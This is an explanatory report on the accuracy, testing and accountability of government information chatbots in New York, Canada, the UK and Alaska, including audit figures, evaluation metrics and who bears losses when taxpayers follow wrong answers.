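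A beta test normally ends when someone decides whether the product is good enough to release or should be dropped. OTI planned no such decision, so it never had to say how accurate the chatbot had to be, and nobody had to approve it as fit for the public. The beta label warned users to expect errors, but the city kept offering the chatbot as a source of official information, and a business could still break the law by following its advice.

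It was also hard to find anyone who would answer for the chatbot's accuracy. When the council member asked Foard whether business owners would get accurate answers, he said that was a question for the tool's "direct business owners", meaning the officials in charge of it. Microsoft told the Associated Press that it was working with city staff to improve the answers. But *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects* (Brennan, 2024) reports that when the city asked what data the model had learned from, Microsoft called this information proprietary. In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, criticized "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI across city agencies. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that by this August the city had only partly carried out his recommendations.

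Zohran Mamdani, the new mayor, decided to close the chatbot while looking for savings. In January 2026, just after succeeding Adams, he called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. His spokesperson told reporters that a member of the transition team had seen the coverage by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested the chatbot as a possible cut, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The spokesperson did not mention the audit or OTI's weekly reports.

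By February 4 the chatbot was offline. A notice on its page said that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. Fraser had told the council that the city collected nothing that identified users, in testimony transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). The city therefore could not have written to the people who had received wrong answers, but it could still have published a list of the false answers it knew about.

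## Canada's tax chatbot: an outside auditor asks the questions

New York's technology office graded its own chatbot, and the city's auditors mostly disputed how it had counted. In Canada, the federal Auditor General's staff did the testing themselves, phoning the Canada Revenue Agency 167 times between February and May 2025 with general questions that anyone might ask. They also tried six questions on the agency's chatbot, Charlie, and on AI tools from other providers. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports that Charlie got two of the six right and the other tools got five. The agency's phone staff answered only 17% of questions about personal taxes accurately.

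The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) launched its chatbot, Charlie, in February 2020 to answer common questions about taxes and benefits. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes it as rule-based, meaning it could only select from prepared replies. Charlie cost more than C$18 million, according to documents tabled in Parliament and cited in Nardi's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). It had received more than 18 million questions, at a cost of about a dollar each.

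### How the auditors scored the answers

The auditors asked about general rules, never about a particular person's account. They scored the replies for accuracy and, separately, for completeness:

| Subject | Accurate | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Personal taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

The report does not define "accurate" or "complete", or list the questions. It gives separate scores for accuracy and completeness. If every complete answer was also accurate, about four in ten of the accurate answers on benefits and business taxes were incomplete.

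Six questions, two on each subject, are far too few to establish Charlie's accuracy. The report also doesn't specify whether Charlie gave false answers to the four it missed or simply failed to help. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told a parliamentary committee that Charlie held only general information on personal income tax and so had trouble with business questions (*Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, openparliament.ca).

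The government disputed the 17% figure for phone staff. Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) points out that it came from only 50 calls, and cites the agency's own reviews of recorded calls, which found 92% accuracy. (17% of 50 calls would be 8.5 calls, so the auditors may have scored questions separately.) In February 2026 the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told MPs that the auditors had "looked at 50 calls out of 32 million", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026).

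The total of 32 million calls hardly affects the margin of error, which depends on the size of the sample. If those 50 calls had been a random selection of the public's general questions on personal tax, the true accuracy would probably have been between 9% and 30%.

A better objection is that the auditors chose the questions, and real callers may ask easier ones. The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, and the percentages they published imply that only eight of these were general calls about personal tax. Staff answered four of the eight accurately, but so few calls are weak evidence. On questions about callers' own accounts, which make up about 80% of calls, staff were accurate 93% of the time for personal taxes, 98% for benefits and 71% for business taxes.

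### Is a chatbot better than the queue?

The best argument for letting a chatbot answer people without review is that the person it replaces may be hard to reach and often wrong, and these results support it. In the year to March 2025, phone staff answered about 10.4 million of the 32.2 million calls the agency received. Callers who chose to speak to someone waited 31 minutes on average, and about one in eight waited more than an hour. The phone system sent another 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering the option of speaking to a person. If a chatbot can give most of these people a correct answer within seconds, an operator that withholds the chatbot until staff can read every reply also does harm.

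Hogan told reporters that Charlie, at 33%, was a little more accurate than the agency's staff on personal taxes, according to The Canadian Press' *Get bad advice from the Canada Revenue Agency?* (2025). But Charlie's six questions were spread evenly over three subjects, while the staff's 17% covers only personal taxes, the subject on which they did worst. The staff's three scores average 42%, or about two and a half right answers out of six, compared with Charlie's two. The audit therefore gives no good reason to think that Charlie was more accurate than the phone staff.

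The other AI tools' score of five out of six is more impressive, but the report doesn't name the tools or say whether the auditors had asked the phone staff the same questions. The argument also applies only to general questions, since Charlie could not see anyone's account. It would be reasonable for a chatbot to take over the general calls, leaving staff more time for the account questions they mostly answer well.

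Comparing accuracy alone leaves out the callers who never get an answer. But someone who gets a false answer in seconds may file her tax return based on it because, unlike a caller who gives up after half an hour on hold, she doesn't realize she still has to find out the rule. How much a fast chatbot helps therefore depends on how much harm its mistakes do, as well as on how many more questions it answers.

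Mistakes also spread differently through a chatbot than through phone staff. A rule-based chatbot gives the same wrong reply to everyone who triggers it, but once someone rewrites the reply, nobody gets the old one again. The CRA had about 4,500 phone staff in March 2025, and a caller who tries again may reach someone better informed, though she can't tell which answer was right. But many employees probably got the same questions wrong, since the report suggests that the auditors repeated a small set. Hogan blamed a lack of tools and too little emphasis on accuracy, and both would affect everyone who answers the phones. A generative chatbot can both repeat an error to many people and give different answers to the same question, as New York's did over housing vouchers.

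The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) records phone calls and keeps transcripts of live chats with staff, so a taxpayer who disputes a wrong answer given by phone can ask the agency to find the recording. The agency retains questions to its current chatbot "temporarily" but does not store people's chat history, according to *CRA's online chat services*. A taxpayer misled by the chatbot therefore needs a screenshot, though she can save the written answer at once.

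### Nine points out of a hundred

The audit also found a likely reason staff gave so many wrong answers. The CRA scored its phone staff out of 100. Productivity was worth 45 points, half for call length and half for keeping to the schedule of shifts and breaks. Quality of service was worth another 45, but only nine of those points were for accuracy and completeness, fewer than the 11.25 for verifying the caller's identity.

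An employee who wasn't sure of a rule could put the caller on hold and look it up, but the longer call counted against her in a category worth 22.5 points, while a correct answer could improve only a category worth nine. This scoring gave staff little reason to check an answer before giving it. The audit does not prove that the scoring caused the errors, and staff also lacked good tools for finding information.

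An institution can stop routinely checking its answers even while it carries out more reviews. When the Auditor General examined the same call centers in 2017, the agency's quality reviews did not assess whether callers got accurate information. By 2024–25 the agency was reviewing more than 132,000 recorded calls a year, up from almost 20,000 the year before. Those reviews took about 130,000 hours but led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training, or less than 30 minutes a year for each employee.

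The reviews also missed faults. The auditors checked 51 of them. Going by the published percentages, the agency's reviewers had passed 45 of those calls as accurate and complete. The auditors judged 43 of the 51 accurate but only 34 complete. In one case, the reviewer had marked a call accurate after assessing just one of the employee's answers, and the others were wrong. When a reviewer did find that staff had misinformed a caller, the auditors saw no sign that anyone had contacted the caller to correct the mistake.

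The agency accepted the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy more weight, and promised to finish reviewing its evaluation system by September 2026. In July 2025, to save money, it had already cut reviews from eight to five per employee per month. At the February 2026 hearing, an MP asked whether the scoring had changed. Melanie Serjak, the assistant commissioner in charge, said it was "a work in progress". Productivity still counted for 45%, and the agency needed to consult the union about changing that.

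### The generative chatbot

Agency documents show that the generative chatbot was already in use before November 2025, when press reports gave the impression that it had replaced Charlie, the older chatbot. A beta version answered more than 1.5 million questions between April and August, according to briefing notes in Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). On November 7 the agency extended it to more topics (Canada Revenue Agency's *100-day Service Improvement Plan*), and the number of web pages it drew on was due to rise from about 6,000 to more than 18,000. The auditors' score of two out of six was for Charlie, although the headline of Nardi's article, which describes Charlie as "wrong most of the time", also calls it "new". The auditors' report contains no results for the generative chatbot, which the agency built itself, according to The Hill Times'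 *From chatbots to translation*.

The agency told Parliament that pre-release tests had suggested an accuracy of "approximately 90%" and that it had once used an "accuracy threshold" of 70%. Nardi took the threshold to mean that Charlie had been wrong 30% of the time, but a threshold is normally the lowest acceptable score, not a measurement. The 90% was a test result, and the agency did not present it as an ongoing target.

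The reported figures don't include how many questions the agency tested, who graded the answers, or how it counted refusals and incomplete answers. Who graded them matters because the audit showed that the agency's reviewers tend to overlook omissions. If the chatbot's graders did the same, many of the answers counted toward the 90% may have been accurate but incomplete. Even if the chatbot was 90% accurate in public use, it would have given about 150,000 wrong answers to the 1.5 million questions people asked it over those five months.

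The agency also said it could not determine exactly how many of the public's questions the chatbot had answered correctly without "a comprehensive review of all interaction transcripts". An exact count would require that, but a random sample would be enough for a good estimate. The agency already calculates the accuracy of its phone answers from a small fraction of its calls. The harder problem is that it may no longer have the chatbot transcripts, since it says it does not store chat history.

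The agency's evidence of success is mostly about use. According to the briefing notes, chat volume rose 243% in a year and chatbot sessions "eliminate phone calls that might have otherwise occurred". User feedback might not reveal wrong answers either. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied with its phone service, but the auditors found that this figure came from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls. The surveys also left out everyone who had failed to reach a person.

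AI Answers, another federal chatbot, has had a more informative test. It answers questions about services across the whole government, and the Canadian Digital Service (2025) ran trials of it. Experts worked with the departments concerned to check answers to 800 questions from the trial, and judged 95% of the English answers and 94% of the French ones accurate. People had asked 332 questions about the CRA's services, so the tax agency could have had its own chatbot's answers checked in the same way. In an example published by Canada.ca (2025), a user asked why his old-age pension still came by check when he had direct deposit for his tax refunds. Because he had stated his mistaken assumption in the question, AI Answers could correct it, explaining that the two programs don't share this information and that he had to sign up separately.

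Nobody outside the agency seems to check its tax chatbot, Charlie, regularly. Anthony Housefather, an MP, pointed out that the audit criticized Charlie but made no recommendation about it. Hogan replied that it was up to the agency's management whether to improve or drop the chatbot. At the February 2026 hearing, Champagne promoted self-service as a way to free the phone lines, and when MPs asked about accuracy, they asked about the phone staff.

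That spring the agency told Global News that the chatbot gave people "reliable, general information". The chatbot's terms say that its answers may not be fully accurate, that people use them at their own risk, and that they should consult "human professionals" or other online sources before making a decision. For someone who can't afford an accountant, the obvious professional to ask is one of the agency's phone staff.

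### What a misled taxpayer can recover

Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt for its chatbot's mistake. The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), in its *Legal obligations*, disclaims responsibility for any damages from using its website and tells readers not to rely on the site for tax advice. But the CRA can waive some of the costs that follow from a wrong answer, on terms more favorable to taxpayers than the headlines suggested.

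If a taxpayer claims a deduction because the agency gave her a wrong answer, and the agency later disallows it, she owes the tax, as the American car salesman would. She may also face interest and a penalty, but she can ask the agency to cancel them under subsection 220(3.1) of the Income Tax Act. The agency's briefing notes list "errors in CRA material" and incorrect information from the CRA as possible grounds for relief.

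That wording covers a chatbot's answer more easily than the US rule on tax penalties does, because the US rule requires written advice from an officer or employee. But the IRS must cancel the penalty when the rule's conditions are met, while Canadian officials decide case by case. The Canadian relief also covers only penalties and interest, so it would not help someone like Dana, who had to pay back the benefit itself.

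The courts cannot cancel the tax either. Rotfleisch's *Why taxpayers cannot rely on advice from the CRA* describes a truck driver whom the agency reassessed for 2011 and 2012 after he acted on information it gave him. The Tax Court dismissed his appeal. Mondaq's *Taxpayer reassessed for acting on information given to him by the CRA* explains that the dispute was about what the law required, and the agency's mistake did not change the law.

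When an MP asked in writing what misled taxpayers could do, the Canada Revenue Agency cited the Taxpayer Bill of Rights, which promises "complete, accurate, clear and timely information". But the Bill is not a law. Western Standard quotes two 2024 rulings, one of which calls it "a service pledge with no force of law".

Western Standard also reported that the agency's commissioner, Bob Hamilton, had told MPs the agency was not financially responsible for its errors. That account goes further than his reply in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #11 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. When the MP Gérard Deltell asked who would pay for the agency's mistakes, Hamilton said that it had processes for such cases but that "they are not ideal". Deltell also asked whether the agency had worked out how much money it had taken from people who had followed its wrong information. Hamilton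 did not give a figure, and neither did Champagne when Deltell asked a similar question four months later.

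## GOV.UK Chat: the operator tests and monitors, and the reader is told to check

The Canada Revenue Agency gave Parliament a test score for its generative chatbot but said little about how it had reached it. The British government has published far more about GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about tax, benefits, driving, visas and most other subjects on the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of DSIT, built and runs the chatbot. GDS added it to the GOV.UK phone app on March 26, 2026, but did not announce it until May 14. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people used it and asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

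No official reads an answer before the user does. GDS relies on automatic checks while the chatbot is working and on staff who study the results afterward. It also asks users to compare each answer with the official page.

### From the web page to the answer

GDS first limits the chatbot's sources, currently to about 80,000 pages of official guidance. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), staff reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each a weight, so that the search favors current guidance over other pages with similar wording. The search index updates when a department changes a page, so fixing an error there can also fix the chatbot's answers.

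The answers can't be better than those pages. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people who cannot afford an adviser, warns in *Finding tax information on GOV.UK* that some official guidance is oversimplified or inaccurate, and that it sometimes changes without announcement. The chatbot also doesn't use the detailed manuals that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, writes for its staff. For that reason ICAEW, the accountants' institute, doubts in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that the chatbot suits complex tax questions.

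GOV.UK Chat also checks the user's question. Software rejects any question that contains an email address, a phone number or a card number. A guardrail, an automatic filter around the language model, blocks harmful or inappropriate questions. The model also sorts questions by what the person seems to want, such as a greeting, a request for advice or an answer from GOV.UK, and picks a way of responding from a fixed list. In the first public pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, so GDS enabled the chatbot to ask a clarifying question when the original is ambiguous.

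A second guardrail checks the model's draft, and the user sees the draft only if it passes. A journalist at the consumer organization Which? ran into these filters when she asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that the chatbot at first told her it could not give advice or could not answer. On her third attempt, she got a message that the response had not met the chatbot's content guidelines.

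Checking a finished draft adds to the time users wait for an answer. During the pilots the average answer took 10.7 seconds, mostly because the more capable models are slower. People were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster replies. GDS is considering showing the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of the guardrails, since users could otherwise read a sentence before the filter rejected it.

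During the pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate response, and the guardrails stopped them all. This is good evidence that the guardrails resist deliberate abuse, but weak evidence about how the chatbot handles honest questions, where the danger is a wrong answer that looks ordinary.

### Tests, logs and alerts

Whenever GDS changes the system, it tests the new version on a set of questions, each paired with an "ideal answer". An automated judge compares the chatbot's replies with these answers. DSIT's transparency record lists factual precision and factual recall among the judge's measures. In tests of this kind, precision is usually the share of facts in the reply that are correct, and recall is the share of facts in the ideal answer that the reply includes.

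The difference matters when a reply to Dana is incomplete, such as "Yes, as long as you earn no more than £800 a month." Suppose the ideal answer contains three facts: that limit, the rule that all her jobs count, and the 14-day deadline for reporting new hours.

- Precision: 1 correct fact out of 1 stated = 100%
- Recall: 1 fact out of the 3 needed = 33%

An operator that measured only precision would give this reply a perfect score. GDS also measures recall. Automated judges make mistakes too, and operators need a way to correct for them. The questions and ideal answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many involve someone with a second job.

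Content designers and subject experts from GDS and other departments also read the logs and grade real conversations for accuracy and completeness. Involving the departments that write the rules makes it more likely that somebody will recognize a false statement about those rules. There was no evidence that the reviewers in New York knew labor or housing law.

After launch, software tracks the chatbot's performance and flags possible safety and quality problems for a person to review. This monitoring matters most for the answers people are getting now, but it is the part of the system GDS has said the least about. GDS's account leaves out what triggers a flag, how many answers staff read, and how soon they read them. A false answer that looks correct may never be flagged.

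The transparency record makes the GOV.UK AI team responsible for monitoring the answers and names the director of products and services as the senior responsible owner. On paper, then, GOV.UK Chat has a named party with an ongoing duty to verify its answers, which the IRS's collection chatbot lacked.

### What the 90% counts

GDS ran two public pilots before the launch. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot was 90% accurate across all topics, up from 76% in the earliest benchmark, and answered 88% of in-scope questions.

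GDS's assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of GOV.UK's published content. Failing answers often address only part of the question. This rule is stricter than New York's, which left answers marked "Room for Improvement" out of the calculation.

If the 90% covers only questions that got an answer, out of every 100 in-scope questions about 79 get an answer that meets the standard, 9 get one that falls short and 12 get no answer.

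If the chatbot had answered all of the first 15,000 questions with 90% accuracy, about 1,500 answers would have been substandard. At an answer rate of 88%, about 1,300 would have been substandard and another 1,800 questions would have gone unanswered. Many of the substandard answers would be incomplete rather than false, but GDS hasn't published the split. If one in five were false, the chatbot would have given 260 to 300 false answers in seven weeks, before the government had advertised it.

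An average can also hide poor accuracy on one subject. If a third of the questions were about tax and the chatbot got 75% of those right, it could still score 90% overall by getting 97.5% of the others right. Tax was among the subjects people asked about most after the soft launch, so a separate score for it would be useful.

People on the team scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from the website pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app. A random sample of 1,338 would give a 90% score a margin of error of less than two percentage points. But GDS combines experts' ratings with automated ones and has not said which ratings produced the 90% score.

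The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence. GDS reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but the team analyzed only 45 survey responses from the app, so these percentages appear to represent 33 and 29 people.

One of GDS's six criteria for a good answer is reliability, which includes giving consistent answers, but it has published no score for this. GDS also says the chatbot does better on government questions than popular consumer AI assistants, but gives no figures. The Open Data Institute has separately tested some of the models behind those assistants.

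### The checks left to the reader

New users of GOV.UK Chat go through three screens. The first covers what the chatbot is for, the second warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check answers against the sources, and the third explains what happens to their data. Every answer links to the pages it is based on. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official guide, calls the tool experimental and explains that AI can confidently give false information. ICAEW's *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* reports that people in the website pilot had to confirm that they understood the limitations before asking anything.

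GDS learned early on that such warnings can fail because people trust GOV.UK. It had invited 1,000 people to try a prototype that ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of inaccurate answers because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care. GDS did not say how many. Their reaction is understandable, since the government has spent years teaching people to trust the site.

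GDS's later accounts don't repeat this finding or report that the problem has gone away. In March 2026 it wrote that users expected accuracy warnings and appreciated features that made answers easy to check. When a reader of that post asked what else the team had learned about managing expectations and building trust, Sam Dub, the lead product manager, described the three screens but not their effect. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) adds that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected from a government, which, if anything, would make them less inclined to check.

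The studies of AI search summaries suggest that people can appreciate a link without opening it. GDS analyzed 4,764 user journeys during the website pilot and could presumably have counted how often people went on to a source page. Its published findings don't include that figure, which would show whether users check the answers as they are told to.

The government's publicity also works against the warning. DSIT's press release for the launch, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "clear, reliable answers instantly" and an end to trawling through thousands of pages. Anyone who double-checks an answer has to go back to those pages. A government campaign page, *Spotting bad tax advice online*, warns that answers from AI chats may mislead and urges people to check GOV.UK for guidance they can trust, although the GOV.UK app itself includes an AI chat.

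GDS has been more cautious about other languages than about English, where it accepts some inaccuracy and relies on readers to catch errors. Which? reports that the chatbot offers no translation because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate.

### Questions from outside

Tax specialists and journalists began testing the chatbot as soon as it launched. LITRG put a range of common tax questions to it in May 2026 and published several of the results in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Dan Neidle's questions, including the one about tax-free childcare, appeared in The Times, and LBC reported on them. These are some of the answers, including those Which? got:

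| Tester | Question | Chatbot's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LITRG | Do I need to file a tax return for £5,000 of bank interest? | This is below the £10,000 level at which savings income requires one, but check whether other reasons apply | Comprehensive and useful |
| LITRG | Is capital gains tax due if someone gives a house to their sister? | No | Seriously misleading, because tax law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value |
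| Neidle | Must I declare and pay tax on two MacBooks sold for £1,300? | It depends on whether the profit is subject to capital gains tax | "Stupid", because a MacBook is not subject to that tax |
| Which? | How does tax on rental income work? | Correct thresholds and registration deadline | Leaves out the rules on mortgage interest and the choice between a £1,000 allowance and actual expenses |

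LITRG concluded that the chatbot was less accurate on tax than the official figure of 90%, but gave no figure of its own and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. Like the reporters' tests in New York, LITRG's tests don't measure how often ordinary users get a wrong answer, but they show that serious errors got through all the automatic checks.

An owner who acts on the answer about the house could face a large tax bill. If a second home has gained £100,000 in value since she bought it, she may owe tax on most of that gain even though her sister paid her nothing. Someone who gives something away has no obvious reason to suspect a tax bill or, therefore, to open the link.

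The chatbot's answer about childcare gave a wrong reason but may have reached the right conclusion. A raise of £1,000 on exactly £99,000 takes someone to the £100,000 limit but not over it, so Neidle may have stayed eligible, as the chatbot said. However, a few pounds of taxable savings interest could have made Neidle ineligible. A reviewer who compared only the chatbot's conclusion with the reference answer might have passed it.

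### "No" in the first line

LITRG's best example concerns the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with their heating bills. A pensioner whose taxable income is above £35,000 has to repay it through the tax system. LITRG told the chatbot about a pension of £33,000 and asked whether the person had to return the payment. The reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment."

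The chatbot's answer is right if the pension is her only income. If she also has £2,500 from a part-time job or a rented room, her income may be over the limit, which would make the answer wrong. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking whether her income was over the limit and linked to the correct guidance. LITRG worried that many people would stop reading at the first line.

Even someone who reads on to the reminder may not benefit from it. The pensioner has just told the chatbot that she gets £33,000, and it has replied that she can keep the money. A reminder to check her income against a £35,000 threshold sounds like a formality, because £33,000 is less. It helps only if she realizes that "income" includes the money from her rented room, which she didn't know when she asked. Dana's cleaning job presents the same problem.

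This answer might well pass GDS's tests, because it includes the threshold, the advice to check and the right link. GDS's criteria cover whether the facts are correct and complete, but none explicitly covers which fact comes first. A reply that opened with "It depends on your total taxable income" would give the same information and be much harder to misread.

The chatbot could also have asked whether she had any other income. It can already ask clarifying questions, but GDS introduced them for ambiguous questions, and hers was clear.

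In this example, it is also hard to tell information from advice. GDS says the chatbot does not attempt to give advice, and the filters blocked a general question about reducing inheritance tax. Yet the chatbot answered a plain "no" to a question about a pensioner's own money. Neidle's complaint that the chatbot "gives the impression it provides advice" seems fair.

### What GDS has published since the launch

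At the launch, GDS said performance was at the same level as in the recent pilot, but it gave no new accuracy figure. Its August article on the app's design gave none either. DSIT's transparency record, which dates from October 2025 and lists no later update, describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, after which GDS would withdraw access.

Ministers have made broader claims. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, said the team had tested the chatbot "to essentially destruction" and that it was "much more accurate than the human context". LBC's report includes no accuracy figure for human staff, and GDS's own posts compare the chatbot with other AI tools, not with helpline staff. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government assessed the chatbot partly through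 "independent evaluation". She named Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, a government body, as partners in security work, but did not name anyone who had independently measured accuracy.

GDS also hasn't said in its posts whether it has corrected the answers that LITRG and Neidle criticized. It doesn't patch individual answers because, in its view, the chatbot covers so many subjects that every improvement has to work across all of them. This makes some sense, since a special rule about giving a house to a sister wouldn't help someone who transfers a flat to his son. But the chatbot may keep giving a false answer after GDS knows about it, whereas staff running a scripted chatbot like Canada's Charlie could rewrite the reply the same day.

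GDS could still add each reported error to its reference questions and publish whether later versions get it right. To reach people who have already read the wrong answer, GDS may be able to place a correction where it appeared, because users sign in to the app and it keeps their conversations for 90 days. New York couldn't do this because its chatbot was anonymous. But GDS stores conversations separately from people's login identities, which protects their privacy but could make such corrections harder to deliver.

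### Who bears the loss

In *Moffatt*, the company that ran the chatbot had also charged the higher fare. In British tax, GDS provides the answer and HMRC collects the money. Suppose the woman who gives her sister a house believes the chatbot, leaves the gain off her tax return and later turns out to owe £10,000. She has to deal with HMRC over the tax and a possible penalty, and HMRC treats the two differently.

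Her chances on the tax itself are poor. HMRC's *ADML1200*, a page from its manual for staff, starts from the position that incorrect advice does not bind HMRC. *When HMRC Gives Wrong Advice* (Needham, 2025) summarizes HMRC's published statement on reliance, under which HMRC will stand by a mistake if the taxpayer could reasonably expect to rely on it and it would be very unfair to do otherwise. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and free of limitations, whether it affected what the taxpayer did, and whether she would end up worse off. A woman who would have given her sister the house anyway would struggle to show that the advice affected what she did.

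Published guidance can also create a "legitimate expectation" in law, meaning that a public body must sometimes honor what it has led people to expect. Pinsent Masons describes a case brought by the company Aozora, in which the Court of Appeal accepted that this could apply to HMRC's guidance on what the law is. But the taxpayer must show that going back on the guidance would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power.

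It is doubtful that a GOV.UK Chat answer counts as a statement by HMRC. Needham lists letters, phone calls, web pages, webchats and social media messages among the forms that HMRC's information takes. GDS's chatbot composes answers from HMRC's pages, but HMRC does not write the answers. If an HMRC page is wrong, the taxpayer can rely on the page, but if the chatbot has misstated a correct page, HMRC can reply that its guidance was right and could be opened with one tap. The rules on reliance are therefore least useful when the chatbot introduces the mistake.

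Her position on the penalty is better. The Accountant's *HMRC issued over 18,000 penalties over careless errors made on tax returns* puts the penalty for a careless error at 0% to 30% of the unpaid tax, or up to £3,000 on her £10,000. She owes no penalty if she took reasonable care. HMRC's *CH81120* tells staff to judge this by the person's abilities and circumstances, so they should expect less of an individual without an adviser than of a large company. They should also expect someone facing an unfamiliar transaction to find out how the tax works or seek advice.

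HMRC already accepts that people can take reasonable care and still make a mistake because of what it told them. *CH81130* rules out a penalty for following HMRC's incorrect advice if the person gave all the details when asking. *CH81131* gives the example of Heidi, who phoned the contact center, gave all the relevant facts and got inaccurate advice. Her advice doesn't need to be in writing, as it would for protection under the American rule on penalties.

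It is uncertain whether someone who asked the chatbot is in Heidi's position, and none of these manual pages mentions chatbots. Which? thinks a person is unlikely to be able to use the chatbot's error to overturn a fine or penalty, because the app repeatedly tells users to double-check and supplies the links. Which?'s *4 ways AI can help with your tax return* quotes HMRC as saying that customers who use AI tools remain responsible for their returns.

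Which? may be too pessimistic about penalties. The test is how careful the taxpayer was, whether or not the chatbot answers on HMRC's behalf. HMRC's *Filing your tax return (part 2)* (2025) lists checking its guidance among the steps a careful person might take. A woman with simple finances who consults the government's tool for explaining that guidance has made a real effort. Her case would be weaker if she had ignored a link directly below the answer, and weaker still if she had left out a relevant fact. The pensioner who mentioned only her pension would have trouble claiming that she gave all the details. GDS makes it harder to give them by telling people not to share personal information, although the chatbot does accept figures such as a salary.

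Even a good case can take a long time to win. Tax Adviser magazine reports that HMRC penalized Mark Beardwood after he relied on incorrect official guidance, and that he had to go to a tribunal to be cleared, in 2018. A taxpayer can't appeal to the tax tribunal against the tax itself on the ground that HMRC misled her. According to Needham, she must complain to HMRC, then go to an independent adjudicator, and finally seek judicial review in the High Court, which he calls "ruinously costly".

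A taxpayer would also have to prove what the chatbot told her. ICAEW's *When can you rely on HMRC guidance?* (2023) advises taxpayers to keep notes of phone calls and printouts of webchats, and LITRG recommends screenshots of GOV.UK Chat's answers. Suppose a landlord asks the chatbot in June 2026 about rent from the tax year that ended in April. The app deletes the conversation after 90 days, in September at the latest, and GDS deletes its log a year after the question. The landlord's return is due by the end of January 2027, and HMRC normally has 12 months after receiving it to open an inquiry. By the time HMRC questions the return, the screenshot may be the only copy of the answer.

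## Two legal-information chatbots checked by legal staff: Alaska's courts and Beagle+

GDS has subject experts grade some of GOV.UK Chat's conversations but hasn't published how many. Two much smaller operators had legal staff check their chatbots and have described the work in more detail. Alaska's court system had staff attorneys help test its chatbot before the public could use it. The People's Law School, a nonprofit in British Columbia that explains the law to the public, also had lawyers test its chatbot, Beagle+, and then read every conversation for roughly the first 18 months.

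### Why Alaska's courts wanted a perfect score

Alaska's court system released the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. AVA answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The legal software company LawDroid built it with court staff. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that advises American courts, provided an initial grant.

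Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, normally releases software once it works well enough and improves it later. In NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026), she said AVA was different because "we need to be 100% accurate". Someone who acts on a wrong or incomplete answer could seriously harm a family or an estate. For example, a personal representative, who settles the estate, might pay the bills in the wrong order and leave nothing for a creditor who should have been paid first.

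The court restricted what AVA could draw on. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes how staff turned official material into pairs of questions and answers and, after early mistakes, vetted everything AVA could refer to. AVA still sometimes went beyond this material during testing. When testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza, an NCSC consultant, said the team had trouble with made-up answers like this whichever model they used.

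AVA also made errors that were harder to spot than an imaginary law school, which many Alaskans would notice. It inferred incorrect legal principles from its sources, and a reader would have to know probate to recognize a false rule that sounds right. Runyon (2025) adds in *Chatbots for justice* that AVA's responses were inconsistent.

### From 91 questions to 16

The team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about an estate, asked AVA each one, recorded the replies and judged how accurate and clear they were. LawDroid then adjusted the chatbot, and the team tested it again. The long list in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) has 89 numbered questions, including a few repeats. Some are specific to Alaska, such as whether the estate can lease out a fishing permit or who inherits stock in an Alaska Native corporation. Others, such as "My husband hits me," test what AVA does when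 someone raises a different and possibly urgent problem.

Running and grading the whole list took too long, so the team cut it to 16 questions. Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services, said they kept some that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones, and some basic ones that people would probably ask often. Court Leader's short list still covers Native stock, missing wills and which creditors to pay first, but not fishing permits, handwritten wills or domestic violence. The short test would therefore not catch a new model's mistakes on those omitted subjects.

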